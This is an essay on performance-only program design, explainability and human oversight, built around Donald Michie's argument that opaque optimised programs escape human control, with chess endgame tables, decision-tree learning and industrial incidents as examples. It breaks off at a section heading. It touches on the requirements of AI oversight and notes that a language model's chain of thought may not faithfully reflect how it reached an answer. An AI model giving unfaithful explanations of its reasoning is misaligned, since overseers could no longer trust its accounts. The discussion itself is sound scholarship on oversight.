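# Performance-only program design, explainability and human oversight

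## Programs, explanations and human oversight

Performance-only design means building or training a computer program solely to do well on its task, as measured by accuracy, speed or cost, without requiring that people can understand how it works. In the early 1980s the British artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie argued that such programs would be opaque even to experts, and that people would lose control of systems that relied on these programs. He proposed designing programs from the start so that people could understand them. His opponents reply that scientists can find out how an opaque system works after it is built, or that supervisors can oversee it without knowing how it works.

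### A table and a rule

Suppose an office wants a program that takes any year from 1901 to 2200 and prints whether it is a leap year. One programmer copies the 300 years from an almanac, with "yes" or "no" beside each. Another programs the Gregorian calendar rule given in the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*: years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. Both programs print the same answer for every year in the range, so a tester who saw only the answers could not tell the programs apart.

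Suppose a user wants to know why 2100 is not a leap year. The table only has a "no" beside 2100. The rule gives her steps to check: 2100 divides by 4, but it is a century year and does not divide by 400. She can also ask why anyone would want such a rule. The cycle of the seasons takes about 365.2422 days, so a calendar that always had 365 would slip by about 24 days a century. A leap day every fourth year, as in Julius Caesar's calendar, makes the average year 365.25 days, which is slightly too long. Dropping three leap days in every 400 years leaves 97, which makes the average 365 + 97/400 = 365.2425 days. Neither program contains the astronomy, but a user can work out the 97 from the rule, which she couldn't do from a table that covers only 300 years.

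Mistakes are also easier to find with the rule. If the first programmer accidentally enters "yes" for 2058, the entry looks like all the others, and catching the error without the rule requires a second almanac. Anyone who knows the rule can catch it by dividing 2058 by four.

Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, worried about huge lookup tables, because computer memory was becoming cheap enough to hold them. They describe a schoolchild who finds square roots hard but squares easy. The child squares every number likely to come up, files the results in order, and then finds roots by reading the table backwards. The answers are right, but the table doesn't show anyone how to calculate a root. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had built a chess program the same way, from a table of four million positions. Michie and Johnston borrowed their complaint from Plato, whose Socrates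 objects that written words "simply return the same answer over and over again" when a reader asks what they mean.

### The terms

"Performance-only" describes the designer's criteria, and the resulting program may have other qualities too. A designer who cared only about speed and accuracy might well have ended up with the leap-year rule, since it is short and runs fast. Performance-only design can produce a readable program, but it gives the designer no reason to prefer one.

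Comprehensibility is how well people can use a program's content themselves after studying it. The leap-year rule does well on this measure because most adults can classify years without the computer after a minute's study. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) used a similar test, asking whether experts could understand rules that a computer had derived from examples and check them in their heads.

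An explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, in terms its user can follow and check. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, the spreadsheet program Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A user who knows the calendar might suppose that the programmers forgot the exception for century years. This explanation is easy to follow and fits the error, but it is wrong. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, counted 1900 as a leap year because this made leap years easier to handle, and that Excel adopted the same assumption so that the two programs could number dates in the same way. The user could have found the mistake in their explanation by testing 2100, which Excel handles correctly but would treat as a leap year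 if the programmers had forgotten the exception.

Human oversight is the ability of responsible people to tell whether a system is working properly and to correct or stop it in time. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties under the Act, the article requires overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Meeting this standard takes more than having a person present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play around running AI systems, reserves the term "overseer" for someone who is systematically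 prepared to monitor the operation and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A clerk who approves every decision without time to read any of them would not qualify.

### Understanding, predicting and correcting

A person may be able to understand a program, predict its outputs or correct it without being able to do the other two. These abilities often occur together, and they are easy to confuse in an argument about oversight.

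A person who has noticed that leap years come every four years, but doesn't know about the century exception, can correctly predict either program's answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. Their prediction for 2100 will be wrong, and there is no sign of the error in the 199 correct predictions before it.

Michie built an example of the less familiar case, understanding without prediction, in the early 1960s. Narayanan (2026), in *Biology in machine intelligence*, describes MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each matchbox stood for a state of the game and held coloured glass beads, and each colour stood for a move. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made that move. A visitor could understand the whole mechanism in a few minutes but still be unable to predict which bead would come out next.

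People may fully understand an error and still choose not to correct it. Microsoft knows why Excel mishandles 1900 and that the error shows in the weekdays of dates before 1 March 1900. It could remove the error but has chosen not to, because almost every date in existing worksheets would move by a day and Excel's date numbers would no longer match those of other programs. People also commonly correct or stop programs without understanding them. A clerk with a reliable almanac can overwrite a wrong entry in the leap-year table without knowing the leap-year rule, and anyone can stop a computer by unplugging it.

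Research on oversight now incorporates part of this distinction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a list of four things that an effective overseer must have: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access is the ability to know what one needs to know. The other two matter because an overseer who knows what to do and has the means may still be too tired or not care. An overseer can have epistemic access without knowing how a program works inside, as the clerk with the almanac did by knowing that one answer was wrong.

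### Five kinds of system

The programs in this debate differ a good deal in how much there is to read in them.

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a specialist's field and can justify it. Michie describes it as a knowledge base plus an inference engine. The knowledge base holds rules such as "if this situation, then this action", and a separate database holds the facts of the current case. In each cycle, the inference engine finds the rules whose "if" part matches the facts, selects one and carries out its "then" part, which may add a new fact, ask the user a question or offer advice. When a user queries the advice, the system displays the sequence of rules that led to it. This is about the simplest faithful explanation possible, because the system displays the same rules it used to reach the advice. Michie considers the ability to explain part of the definition. In his view,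 a program that decides well but cannot explain its decisions in terms an expert can relate to might be a valuable product, but it is not an expert system.

Mycin, a Stanford system for diagnosing infections, let users request the reason for a question. In a consultation that Michie and Johnston reprint, the screen shows a question about whether the patient has had urinary surgery, and the user types WHY instead of answering. Mycin then displays its current goal, identifying an organism, along with four facts it already has about that organism and the rule that would point to the bacterium *E. coli* if two further conditions held. Someone had stored the English text alongside each rule, but the machine ran on a coded version, so the explanation was faithful only to the extent that the two matched.

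A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year* is one, with three questions about whether the year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400. People can write decision trees by hand, and computers can derive them from examples. ID3, an algorithm by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan, starts with cases that somebody has already sorted into positive and negative, each described by the same list of attributes, and produces a tree that separates them. A tree with three questions is easy to understand, but a larger one can be hard to follow. Quinlan also produced a tree of 177 nodes for a chess ending, and it ran five times faster than the best program he could write for the task himself. A chess master who looked at the tree could not understand it, and Michie described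 it as "completely opaque."

Neural networks have no rules to display. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as layers of connected nodes, in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and the patterns the network responds to emerge from those adjustments rather than from anything a programmer wrote. The finished network is a very large collection of numbers, with nothing like Mycin's stored sentences attached.

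Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, gives a program positive feedback for outputs its trainers want and negative feedback for outputs they do not. MENACE was trained this way. After it lost a game, the operator removed the beads that had chosen its moves, and after it won, he added more beads of the same colours. The machine could learn to play a perfect game, but a box full of green beads shows only that the green move has done well from that position. A player who wants to know why has to work it out from the game itself.

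A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. Developers usually then train it further using rewards. Many of these models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. This reads like an explanation, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### Michie and his two claims

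Michie (1923–2007) was a teenage codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where he befriended Alan Turing, and then became a geneticist. His embryo research with Anne McLaren in the 1950s helped lay the foundations for in-vitro fertilisation. He moved to artificial intelligence in the early 1960s and in 1966 set up a department at Edinburgh that, according to Narayanan, was the world's first university department for machine intelligence. His *Curriculum Vitae* at the University of Edinburgh shows that he founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1984, the year of *The Creative Computer*.

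Michie had helped develop the methods he warned about. ID3 came out of a chess problem he set, and the University of Edinburgh's *Donald Michie Home Page* records a 1996 medal for developing machine learning into "an industrial-strength tool."

In the introduction to their book, Michie and Johnston write that computer systems must fit the "human window", Michie's name for the range of programs that need little enough memory and calculation for a person to follow. Otherwise, they write, the systems will become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control." That sentence contains two claims that need different evidence.

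The weaker claim is that experts are unlikely to understand programs that come from performance-only design. Researchers can test this by giving experts such programs and seeing what they can do with them. The claim allows for lucky exceptions like the leap-year rule, so refuting it would require showing that experts can usually understand these programs, perhaps with the help of tools for studying them after training.

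The stronger claim, that human oversight of such programs is therefore impossible, needs the further premise that people who do not understand how a system works cannot tell whether it is working properly, or cannot correct it in time. Michie and Johnston support this with an imagined case in which two supervisors are watching a system that runs a factory, a transport network or a defence installation, and it does something bizarre. The supervisors cannot tell whether it has malfunctioned or made a good decision they do not understand. If they intervene, they may ruin a sound plan, and if they wait, they may let a failure continue. The system can only repeat its decision. Michie and Johnston conclude that a system's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable". For example, an officer who gets a warning of incoming missiles must be able to ask what the warning is based on, and to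 find out if it is based on a mistake.

Michie applied the stronger claim only to complex tasks with a great deal at stake. He and Johnston thought that if a program schedules jobs better than a human project director, the director will feel little need to look inside it. In 1985 Michie wrote that a black box was tolerable in some applications, but that the control software of nuclear power stations and the American missile warning system were different.

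The weaker claim, that experts are unlikely to understand a given program, does not support the full conclusion. Even if oversight requires understanding, it follows only that experts are unlikely to be able to oversee the program. Oversight also comes in degrees. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, calls oversight effective when it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and accepts that it cannot deal with every risk. The framework says only that transparency, explainability and the communication of uncertainty "may be prerequisites for effective oversight." A critic of Michie can grant that nobody understands the program and still deny that oversight requires understanding, because supervisors can check results against known answers, restrict what the system can do, and switch it off. Another critic can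 agree with Michie that oversight requires understanding, but hold that people can acquire it after the system is built.

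## Michie's argument that optimised programs fall outside human understanding

Michie's weaker claim was that experts are unlikely to understand a program written only for performance. Michie and Johnston argue for it in the third chapter of their book by comparing a computer with a brain. Both store information and calculate with it, but a computer does so much more of each that its most efficient method is usually one that no person could carry out. In their view, people cannot follow a method that requires far more memory and calculation than they can manage.

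### What a brain can store and calculate

The book gives these estimates for the brain, with an error of about 50 per cent.

| Capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information passing through any one input or output channel | 30 bits per second |
| Information a person can explicitly store by the age of 50 | 10 billion bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Items in short-term memory | 7 |
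| Time to reach a "chunk" in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Transfer of a chunk's elements to short-term memory | 3 per second |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Thirty answers are enough to pick one photograph out of a billion, because doubling 1 thirty times gives about 1.07 billion. Michie used the same figures with the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* (Muggleton and Michie, 1996). They put the error at 30 per cent and traced the numbers mainly to psychological studies from the 1950s to the 1970s.

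A chess program that chooses its move by looking ahead might examine a million positions. The Cray 1, one of the fastest computers of the time, carried out 80 million instructions per second. If each position took a thousand instructions, the Cray 1 would finish in 12.5 seconds. A person judging 18 positions a second would need more than 15 hours without a break, and this estimate is generous to the person because it counts each position as a single discrimination.

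A programmer can avoid the search by storing the right move for every position. Suppose the table has four million entries of 10 bits each. (The 10 is only an assumption. Naming a move takes about 5 bits, and naming the position takes another 22.) The computer goes straight to the entry it needs, but a person reading the whole table at 30 bits per second would take about 15 days to get through its 40 million bits.

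The uncertainty in the estimates makes little difference. If the rate of 18 per second is wrong by half in either direction, the search takes a person between 10 and 31 hours. A supervisor who has to act within a minute can't spend 15 hours checking a decision, but an accident investigator can, so the figures don't rule out studying these programs. By the book's estimate, the table would fill less than half of one per cent of what a person can store by the age of 50. Short-term memory is a more serious obstacle, because a reader who can keep seven items in mind will forget the first positions long before reaching the last. Michie and Johnston were also thinking of much bigger tables. Memories of a trillion bits already existed, and reading one would take a person over a thousand years.

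Experts work within the same mental limits as everyone else. According to the book, people famous for mental arithmetic are good at quickly finding a plan that makes the arithmetic easy, not especially good at calculating. Chess masters likewise rely on learned patterns, which take little calculation to apply. An efficient method for a brain is therefore very different from an efficient method for a Cray supercomputer.

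### Looking up and looking ahead

Michie (1982), in *High-Road and Low-Road Programs*, described a class of problems for which no program is both short enough and fast enough to be practical. Examples include scheduling transport and allocating jobs in a workshop. For roughly the first twenty years of computing, programmers mostly left these problems to human experts, who found answers that were good enough. Cheaper memory and faster processors then made very large programs and very heavy calculations more practical. Programmers had less need for a compromise between program size and the amount of calculation, although a person would still need one.

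A look-up program, like the leap-year table, does almost no calculation, and the only reason it can give for an answer is a stored entry. A look-ahead program stores little and works through a branching tree of possibilities each time. It can print every step, but a tree with a million branches doesn't help someone who wants a reason. Michie and Johnston call the first kind "shallow" and the second "deep". The human window is the narrow band between these extremes. The phrase "human window" had already appeared in the subtitle of Michie (1982), *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*.

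The book treats a program's power as separate from its depth. Ken Thompson's chess program Belle was both deep and powerful. It contained little chess knowledge, but it examined several million positions for each move and could beat 499 out of 500 players. Programs inside or outside the window might be strong or weak, so Michie and Johnston did not need to argue that opaque programs perform badly.

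A look-ahead program doesn't have to print everything it examined, which weakens this part of the argument. To show that a move wins by force, it needs only one move for the winner at each turn, but every possible reply by the opponent. If a player always has 30 moves to choose from, a win that takes three moves by each side has 30³ = 27,000 final positions to check, instead of 30⁶ = 729 million. A person could check them in 25 minutes at the book's rate. A win that takes five moves by each side has 30⁵ = 24.3 million final positions, which would take nearly 16 days. Printing only the proof helps people follow somewhat longer searches, but there are soon too many positions for a person to check.

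### Thompson's table

Thompson also wrote the look-up program that Michie and Johnston use as their main example. It played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and a chess master would normally expect to win with it against anyone. Thompson had a computer work backwards through all four million positions to find the best move in each, and stored the moves in a table. When the program played the losing side, it chose the move that would delay defeat longest.

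In 1977 he presented the program at a computing conference in Toronto and invited two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to beat it. They tried many times but could not win, although every position they faced was a winning one.

The main rule players learn about this ending is never to separate the king and rook, because the rook needs the king to protect it from the queen. The rule is efficient for a brain because it takes almost no memory and a player can apply it at a glance. The program broke it repeatedly, because in some positions a narrow line of play let the separated pieces hold out longer. Berliner and Day found these moves bizarre and kept missing the best reply.

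The two masters wanted to know what the strategy was, but Thompson could only answer that the move was in the table. A master can explain a move by its purpose, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The table listed moves without their purposes, so Thompson had no such explanation to print out.

This is good evidence for the weaker claim. The program played the ending correctly, the people who failed to understand it were experts in the game, and its author was there to answer questions. A chess master also could not understand the tree that Quinlan's algorithm produced for another chess ending. But Berliner and Day were playing against the table at a conference, and comprehensibility depends on what people can do after studying a program. Strong players later learned, with practice, to win against such tables.

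Some of the moves may also have no short explanation. If one move delays defeat for 28 moves and another for 27, the only reason to prefer the first may be the count itself. A program built from rules that people can follow would then sometimes choose the second move and play slightly worse.

### The technomorphic objection

An engineer might ask why anyone should accept the program that plays worse. Michie and Johnston call this view "technomorphic" and present it fairly. It holds that machines and brains differ in how easily they remember and calculate, so the best method for one will differ from the best method for the other. If Anatoly Karpov, then the world chess champion, cannot search a million positions in his head, the engineer would see no reason for a programmer to copy that limitation.

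Michie and Johnston agree that designing for performance alone gets the most out of the machine, but they argue that efficiency is not the only criterion and that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency." They think society can afford the sacrifice because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. For example, they would prefer robots working together in a factory to speak aloud in synthesised voices, rather than exchange signals by wire, radio or infra-red beam, so that human supervisors could listen in. Speech is a slow way for machines to communicate, but a factory owner could make up for some of the delay with faster processors.

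Cheaper hardware is a good answer if transparency only requires more time or memory, but a poor one if it reduces accuracy. If a readable program for medical diagnosis misses an illness that an opaque one would have caught, a faster processor won't necessarily help. The chapter gives no estimate of how much accuracy designers would have to give up, or of how much would be too much. Falling hardware prices also make it easier to choose opaque programs, as they did with huge look-up tables.

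### Adding an explanation afterwards

Michie and Johnston doubt that adding an explanation to an efficient but opaque program can make it understandable when the subject is complex. They compare a user-friendly display on such a program to a powerful telescope for people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the earth. In their view, the program itself has to represent the problem using concepts that its users already have.

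This requirement is separate from the limits on memory and calculation, and the argument depends on both. The leap-year table contains 300 yes-or-no answers, or at most 300 bits. By the book's estimate, a person could read it in ten seconds, and it would take up almost none of their long-term memory. A program can therefore be small enough for the human window and still explain nothing. Muggleton and Michie later defined an interaction with a machine as intelligible if the concepts the machine uses in it are logically equivalent to some of the user's own, and they allowed both sets of concepts to grow.

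The telescope is only an analogy, and elsewhere Michie is less pessimistic about explaining an opaque program after it is built. He and Johnston imagine a chemist with an enormous table that identifies compounds from their mass spectra. The chemist is exasperated because the table gives the right answers without reasons. They suggest that chemists might be provoked into working out new theories to explain the table's contents, which they say would be a good thing. In 1985 Michie wrote that computers could compress such tables into short rules that describe and explain them. On both accounts, people may come to understand a look-up program that nobody designed to be understood. Michie's objection still holds in that somebody has to do the work of explaining the program, and adding an explanation as decoration does not replace that work.

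### Experts who cannot explain themselves

The masters' complaint about Thompson's table also applies, to some extent, to the masters themselves. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, argued that people cannot describe most of their highly developed skills. In an example he took from a psychology textbook, a skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds with hardly any mistakes, but takes several minutes to write the letters on a diagram of a blank keyboard and often makes errors. Typists say that they can find some letters only by starting to type them and noticing where the finger goes. Michie thought that if a skill involves making each decision in less than a second, the best performers can tell an observer nothing about how they do it.

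Society routinely trusts people with such skills, so there cannot be a general rule against relying on decision-makers who are unable to explain their decisions. Michie and Johnston partly answer this by saying that it is not very hard to tell that a policeman directing traffic is drunk or mad. People know a great deal about how other people go wrong and can often see it happening. If an air traffic program unexpectedly sends East Coast flights to Dallas, its supervisors have no comparable experience to draw on. This distinction is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The danger now comes from a program that is opaque and also fails in unfamiliar ways, so supervisors could reduce it by learning how the program fails, even if they never learned how it works.

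### Three Mile Island, Hoogovens and the missile alerts

Thompson's program endangered nobody when it separated its king and rook, but Michie and Johnston also cite accidents and near-accidents in industry and defence to show that opacity leads to a loss of control.

Early on 28 March 1979, a small valve stuck at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost its supply of secondary cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open and released radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off within the first few minutes. The shift supervisor remembered that nearly every alarm on one panel was lit, and an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission testified that he could not follow what was happening. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' mistakes, which it attributed to confusion, had turned a minor incident into a serious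 accident.

Michie and Johnston compare the flood of alarms to the output of a look-ahead program, which also gives people more than they can absorb. The comparison fits the operators' experience, but their confusion came from stuck valves and a control room that presented far too much information at once, not from an optimised program. A display that put the most important alarms first might have helped a great deal, without any change to how the reactor worked. The accident does show that people who cannot tell what is happening may intervene and make things worse.

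The Hoogovens steel mill at IJmuiden in the Netherlands is a closer match. In 1975 the company installed a highly automated rolling mill there and was shocked when output fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators had become so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control positions unattended. The operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the computer's programs, so they stood back until something was clearly going wrong and then intervened too late. The consultants recommended displays that would show the state of the process and also help operators understand the automation's decisions.

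At the mill, a lack of understanding did lead to poor oversight, as the stronger claim predicts. But it was the operators who did not understand the programs, and someone had worked out the control theory they were struggling with. The weaker claim is about experts, and nothing in this case shows that experts found the programs opaque. The designers had also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see the metal they were rolling. That alone might have made them hesitate, however simple the programs were.

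The third example is from 1979 and 1980, when the North American Air Defense Command sent out three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack on the United States in eight months. An operator caused the first by loading a tape meant for an exercise. A single faulty integrated circuit caused the second, and the third was apparently a deliberate attempt to reproduce the second as a test. Each alert lasted only a few minutes before somebody cancelled it.

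Even a perfectly readable program would have raised the same alarm if someone had fed it the exercise tape. The officers needed a way to find out that the warning rested on bad data, and the quick cancellations suggest that they had one. The episode supports Michie and Johnston's demand that people be able to refute a system's decisions, but it is weak evidence that they must first understand the program, since checking a warning against another source might be enough.

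These cases show that operators do badly when they cannot tell what a system is doing. But bad displays, poor preparation and faulty parts can confuse operators even when the system's designers understand it well. None of the cases involves a program like Thompson's, which was correct but which experts could not follow. The cases therefore support the claim about oversight less firmly than the chess case supports the claim about opacity.

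Programs can also become opaque for reasons other than performance-only design. Michie reported in 1985 that a two-year study for the European Economic Community had found worrying opacity in hand-written programs. He expected automatically generated programs to make the problem worse. Large programs can become hard to follow because many people have added to them over the years, and asking designers to care about more than performance would not by itself prevent that.

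### Black boxes and certificates

Michie and Johnston accepted black boxes for simpler tasks but gave two reasons for requiring transparency elsewhere. Some problems are so hard that a person and a machine have to work on them together, which they can do only if each can use the other's reasoning. Other problems involve life and death or the management of an economy, and these require transparency because the possible harm is so large.

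These reasons can apply separately. A very difficult puzzle may matter only to the people solving it, while a simple program may control something dangerous. If a program only has to close a valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit, engineers can test it thoroughly even if its code is hard to read. The second reason is therefore strongest when the task is complex as well as dangerous, because testers can't try every situation.

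Michie and Johnston's medical example shows what can happen when designers ignore this advice. Doctors were using a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain but could not explain its conclusions. Michie and Johnston write that it could save lives, but that the doctors kept using it only because their superiors pressured them. They conclude that clinicians cannot feel confident about a black box. The case also partly counts against their argument. If the program was good at diagnosis, patients were better off when doctors followed its unexplained advice, and the doctors' reluctance was itself a risk. The example shows that people may refuse to use an opaque system, but whether they should depends on its accuracy.

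Michie and Johnston end the chapter by suggesting that computer systems might one day need certificates, as cars need certificates of roadworthiness. Governments had more recently begun to consider whether a car was too noisy or gave off poisonous fumes. Michie and Johnston treat opacity as a kind of pollution too, which a machine can produce even when it does its job well. If large numbers of people depended on a system, the authorities could refuse to certify it because its strategies were too complex for anyone to understand.

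The chapter does not say how to measure opacity, whereas an inspector can measure noise and fumes with an instrument. Even researchers found comprehensibility hard to measure. According to Muggleton and Michie, the European Statlog project compared about 20 learning algorithms on about 20 large industrial datasets between 1990 and 1993, but nobody in it tried to measure how well people could understand the results.

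The proposal also leaves open who has to understand the system. The operators at Hoogovens could not follow programs whose theory somebody else had worked out. The mill might still have passed if certification had depended on the opinion of control engineers. If it had depended on the operators' understanding, the mill might have failed, or the company might have had to train them better.

An inspector would also have to decide how much of a program a person should be able to follow at once. If the human window applies to the whole program, almost any system large enough to run a power station will fall outside it. If it applies to each part, a very large program could pass, as long as the parts are small and each matches something an expert already has a name for.

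## Building programs from concepts an expert can name

Michie developed his remedy for opaque programs in response to a result that worried him. In 1978, while teaching at Stanford, he asked his class to write a program for the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight that could recognise at a glance whether the side with the knight was about to lose. Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, wrote ID3 to solve the problem. He then tried a harder version, in which the side with the rook needs a move that lets it take the knight or give checkmate on its next turn, whatever the opponent replies. Michie reported that chess masters could take half a minute to judge one of these positions and occasionally got it wrong.

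Quinlan spent months writing his best program for the harder version by hand. ID3 took 34 seconds to produce an equally accurate one from 715 examples, using 49 yes-or-no attributes that people had already worked out. This was the fast tree that had baffled a chess master. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) gives the size of a correct tree for these examples as about 150 nodes, fewer than Michie's 177. The game's 1.4 million positions reduce to 715 different combinations of the attributes, so the examples covered more of the game than their number suggests.

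This was an excellent result by the standards of performance-only design, but Michie wanted programs that were just as accurate and whose parts an expert would recognise.

### How ID3 chooses its questions

Quinlan explains the algorithm with 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unnamed activity and five unsuitable. Each morning has four attributes: outlook, temperature, humidity and whether it is windy. ID3 has to decide which attribute to ask about first. It picks the one that removes the most uncertainty, which it measures in bits. For a group with p suitable mornings and n unsuitable ones, the uncertainty is

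I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)).

This is 0 if every morning in the group has the same verdict and 1 if the group is evenly split. For all 14 mornings it is 0.940. Asking about the outlook divides them into three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

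Weighting each group by its size gives an average of (5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694. The question about outlook therefore removes about 0.246 bits. Humidity would remove 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 puts outlook at the top of the tree. Overcast mornings need no more questions. ID3 then repeats the calculation for the sunny mornings, where humidity separates the good from the bad, and for the rainy ones, where wind does, so temperature never appears in the tree.

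When there are thousands of examples, ID3 starts with a random sample. It builds a tree from the sample, tests it on the remaining examples, and adds some of the ones the tree got wrong to the sample. Then it discards the tree and builds another. Michie wrote that a hard problem might take 19 or 20 rounds.

The formula doesn't measure whether a question would seem natural to a person. This is harmless in a tree with three questions but matters in one with dozens. Suppose a chess player thinks of "the knight has no safe square" as a single idea. If no attribute represents it, ID3 has to build it from several others, and may do so differently in different branches, so the player would find pieces of a familiar idea scattered around the tree. Quinlan acknowledged that experts often recognise little in the trees ID3 produces for their own subjects.

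Smaller decision trees are not necessarily easier to understand. Quinlan describes a variant of ID3 from a group in Ljubljana that allowed only two answers to each question, so some of an attribute's values had to be grouped together. Its trees were smaller and more accurate, but people found them harder to understand.

### Structured induction

Programmers usually deal with a large task by dividing it into procedures and giving each one a name. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, applied the same idea to learning from examples. At the time, people who built expert systems mostly interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules, and they counted one finished rule per working day as adequate progress. Shapiro thought that experts were poor at stating their rules but good at judging cases, and at saying what they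 looked at when they judged them. His method uses the abilities that experts do have:

1. The expert looks at some cases and names the properties that matter for judging them.
2. A programmer writes a short test for each property that is simple enough. If a property is too complicated, it becomes a problem in its own right, and the expert names the properties that matter for that.
3. Starting with the problems at the bottom, the expert supplies examples with verdicts, and ID3 learns a small tree for each problem.
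4. The expert reads the tree and tries it on new cases. If it gets one wrong, the expert adds that case to the examples and ID3 builds a new tree.
5. The finished tree takes the name of its property, and the tree above can use it as a single question.

When two examples match on every property but have different verdicts, either the expert has misjudged one of them or a property is missing or badly defined. In an interview, a missing property could easily go unnoticed.

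The expert supplies the concepts and the verdicts, and ID3 works out how to combine the concepts to reach the verdicts. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie argues that the machine has to do this part because experts can list the half-dozen or so things they check, but cannot explain precisely enough for a programmer how they combine the results into a decision.

Shapiro also limited each tree to at most seven properties and tried to keep the code for each basic test short enough to fit on one screen. When one test grew to 55 lines, he turned it into a small tree of its own.

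### Nine small trees for a chess ending

Shapiro's main test was a chess ending in which White has a king and pawn against Black's king and rook. The pawn is on a7, one step from becoming a queen, with White to move. There are 209,718 legal positions, and the program has to determine whether White can win each one. As far as Shapiro knew, nobody had written a full set of rules for this ending, and the masters he consulted doubted that anyone could.

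His finished theory uses 36 basic attributes and eight concepts that the expert named, arranged in four levels. This is the top tree in paraphrase, with the number of positions that each test settles:

| Test, in order | If yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White capture the rook safely? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black profit from a simple delay to the pawn's promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
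| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

A skewer is an attack that forces a king to move, so the attacker can take the piece behind it. The questions about a delay and a delayed skewer each lead to another tree. The questions in the tree for delays are whether Black is threatening checkmate, whether White's king is on the promotion square, whether that king is in check, and whether Black has a double attack or a hidden check. Some of these questions have their own trees.

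The program can also print its route through the trees. In one of Shapiro's examples, White's king is on g8, Black's king is on c7 and Black's rook is on d4. The printout shows that White cannot take the rook, that Black does not control the promotion square, and that there is no mate threat. Then, for the question about a double attack, it shows that White's king is on the edge of the board and that Black's king guards the square the rook needs. A chess player can check this on a board. If White promotes to a queen on a8, the rook moves to d8 and attacks both the king and the queen. If the queen takes the rook, Black's king takes the queen, and neither side has enough pieces left to win.

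ID3 could also handle the ending with a single tree built directly from the basic attributes. Michie reported that this tree had 83 nodes and called it "an end-game theory for Martians." Shapiro's nine trees have 108 nodes in total, so the readable version is larger, but a reader can follow it because each tree is short and answers a question that chess players already ask.

The readable version also contains a redundant test. The tree for a king in check tests whether White can capture the rook safely, although the top tree has already dealt with every position where White can. The expert included the test because it makes sense when thinking about checks in isolation. Performance-only design would remove it because it never affects the result.

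Shapiro measured how much the expert's structure contributed. Before anyone asks a question, the uncertainty about whether a position is won is 0.959 bits, by the formula used for the Saturday mornings. The nine trees, which took only 61 examples to build, remove all of it. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same examples without the structure, the resulting trees removed an average of 0.151 bits. He concluded that the structure supplied about 84 per cent of the theory's power to classify positions. He noted that some of the difference might come from ID3 itself, which had to handle all the attributes at once without the structure. ID3 could produce a perfect tree without the structure, but only with 175 examples.

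The structure made mistakes easier to repair. Shapiro built the theory from experts' judgements alone and later compared it with a complete table of calculated answers. The theory misjudged 15 of the 209,718 positions. Using the printed explanations, he corrected these errors in two hours, whereas similarly subtle errors had previously taken about twenty times as long. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table, which counted a position as a win for White although taking the rook and promoting to a queen or a rook would stalemate Black. That the readable theory helped to correct an exhaustive calculation is good evidence that comprehensibility can help people oversee a program.

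There is less evidence that other people could learn the theory. Michie wrote that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt they were dealing with a mind that understood the ending better than they did, but they might have felt this without being able to use the rules themselves. Shapiro knew nothing about the ending when he began and could later discuss it on equal terms with a US national master, but he had spent the time in between building the theory. A proper test would have players study the trees for the first time and then judge new positions. Later researchers ran tests of this kind on other learned rules.

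Other methods might also produce a readable theory. Michie mentions that the computer scientist Brian Gaines claimed to have obtained a transparent solution from the same basic attributes by learning rules with exceptions. Michie thought it was too early to judge.

### What the experts' time buys

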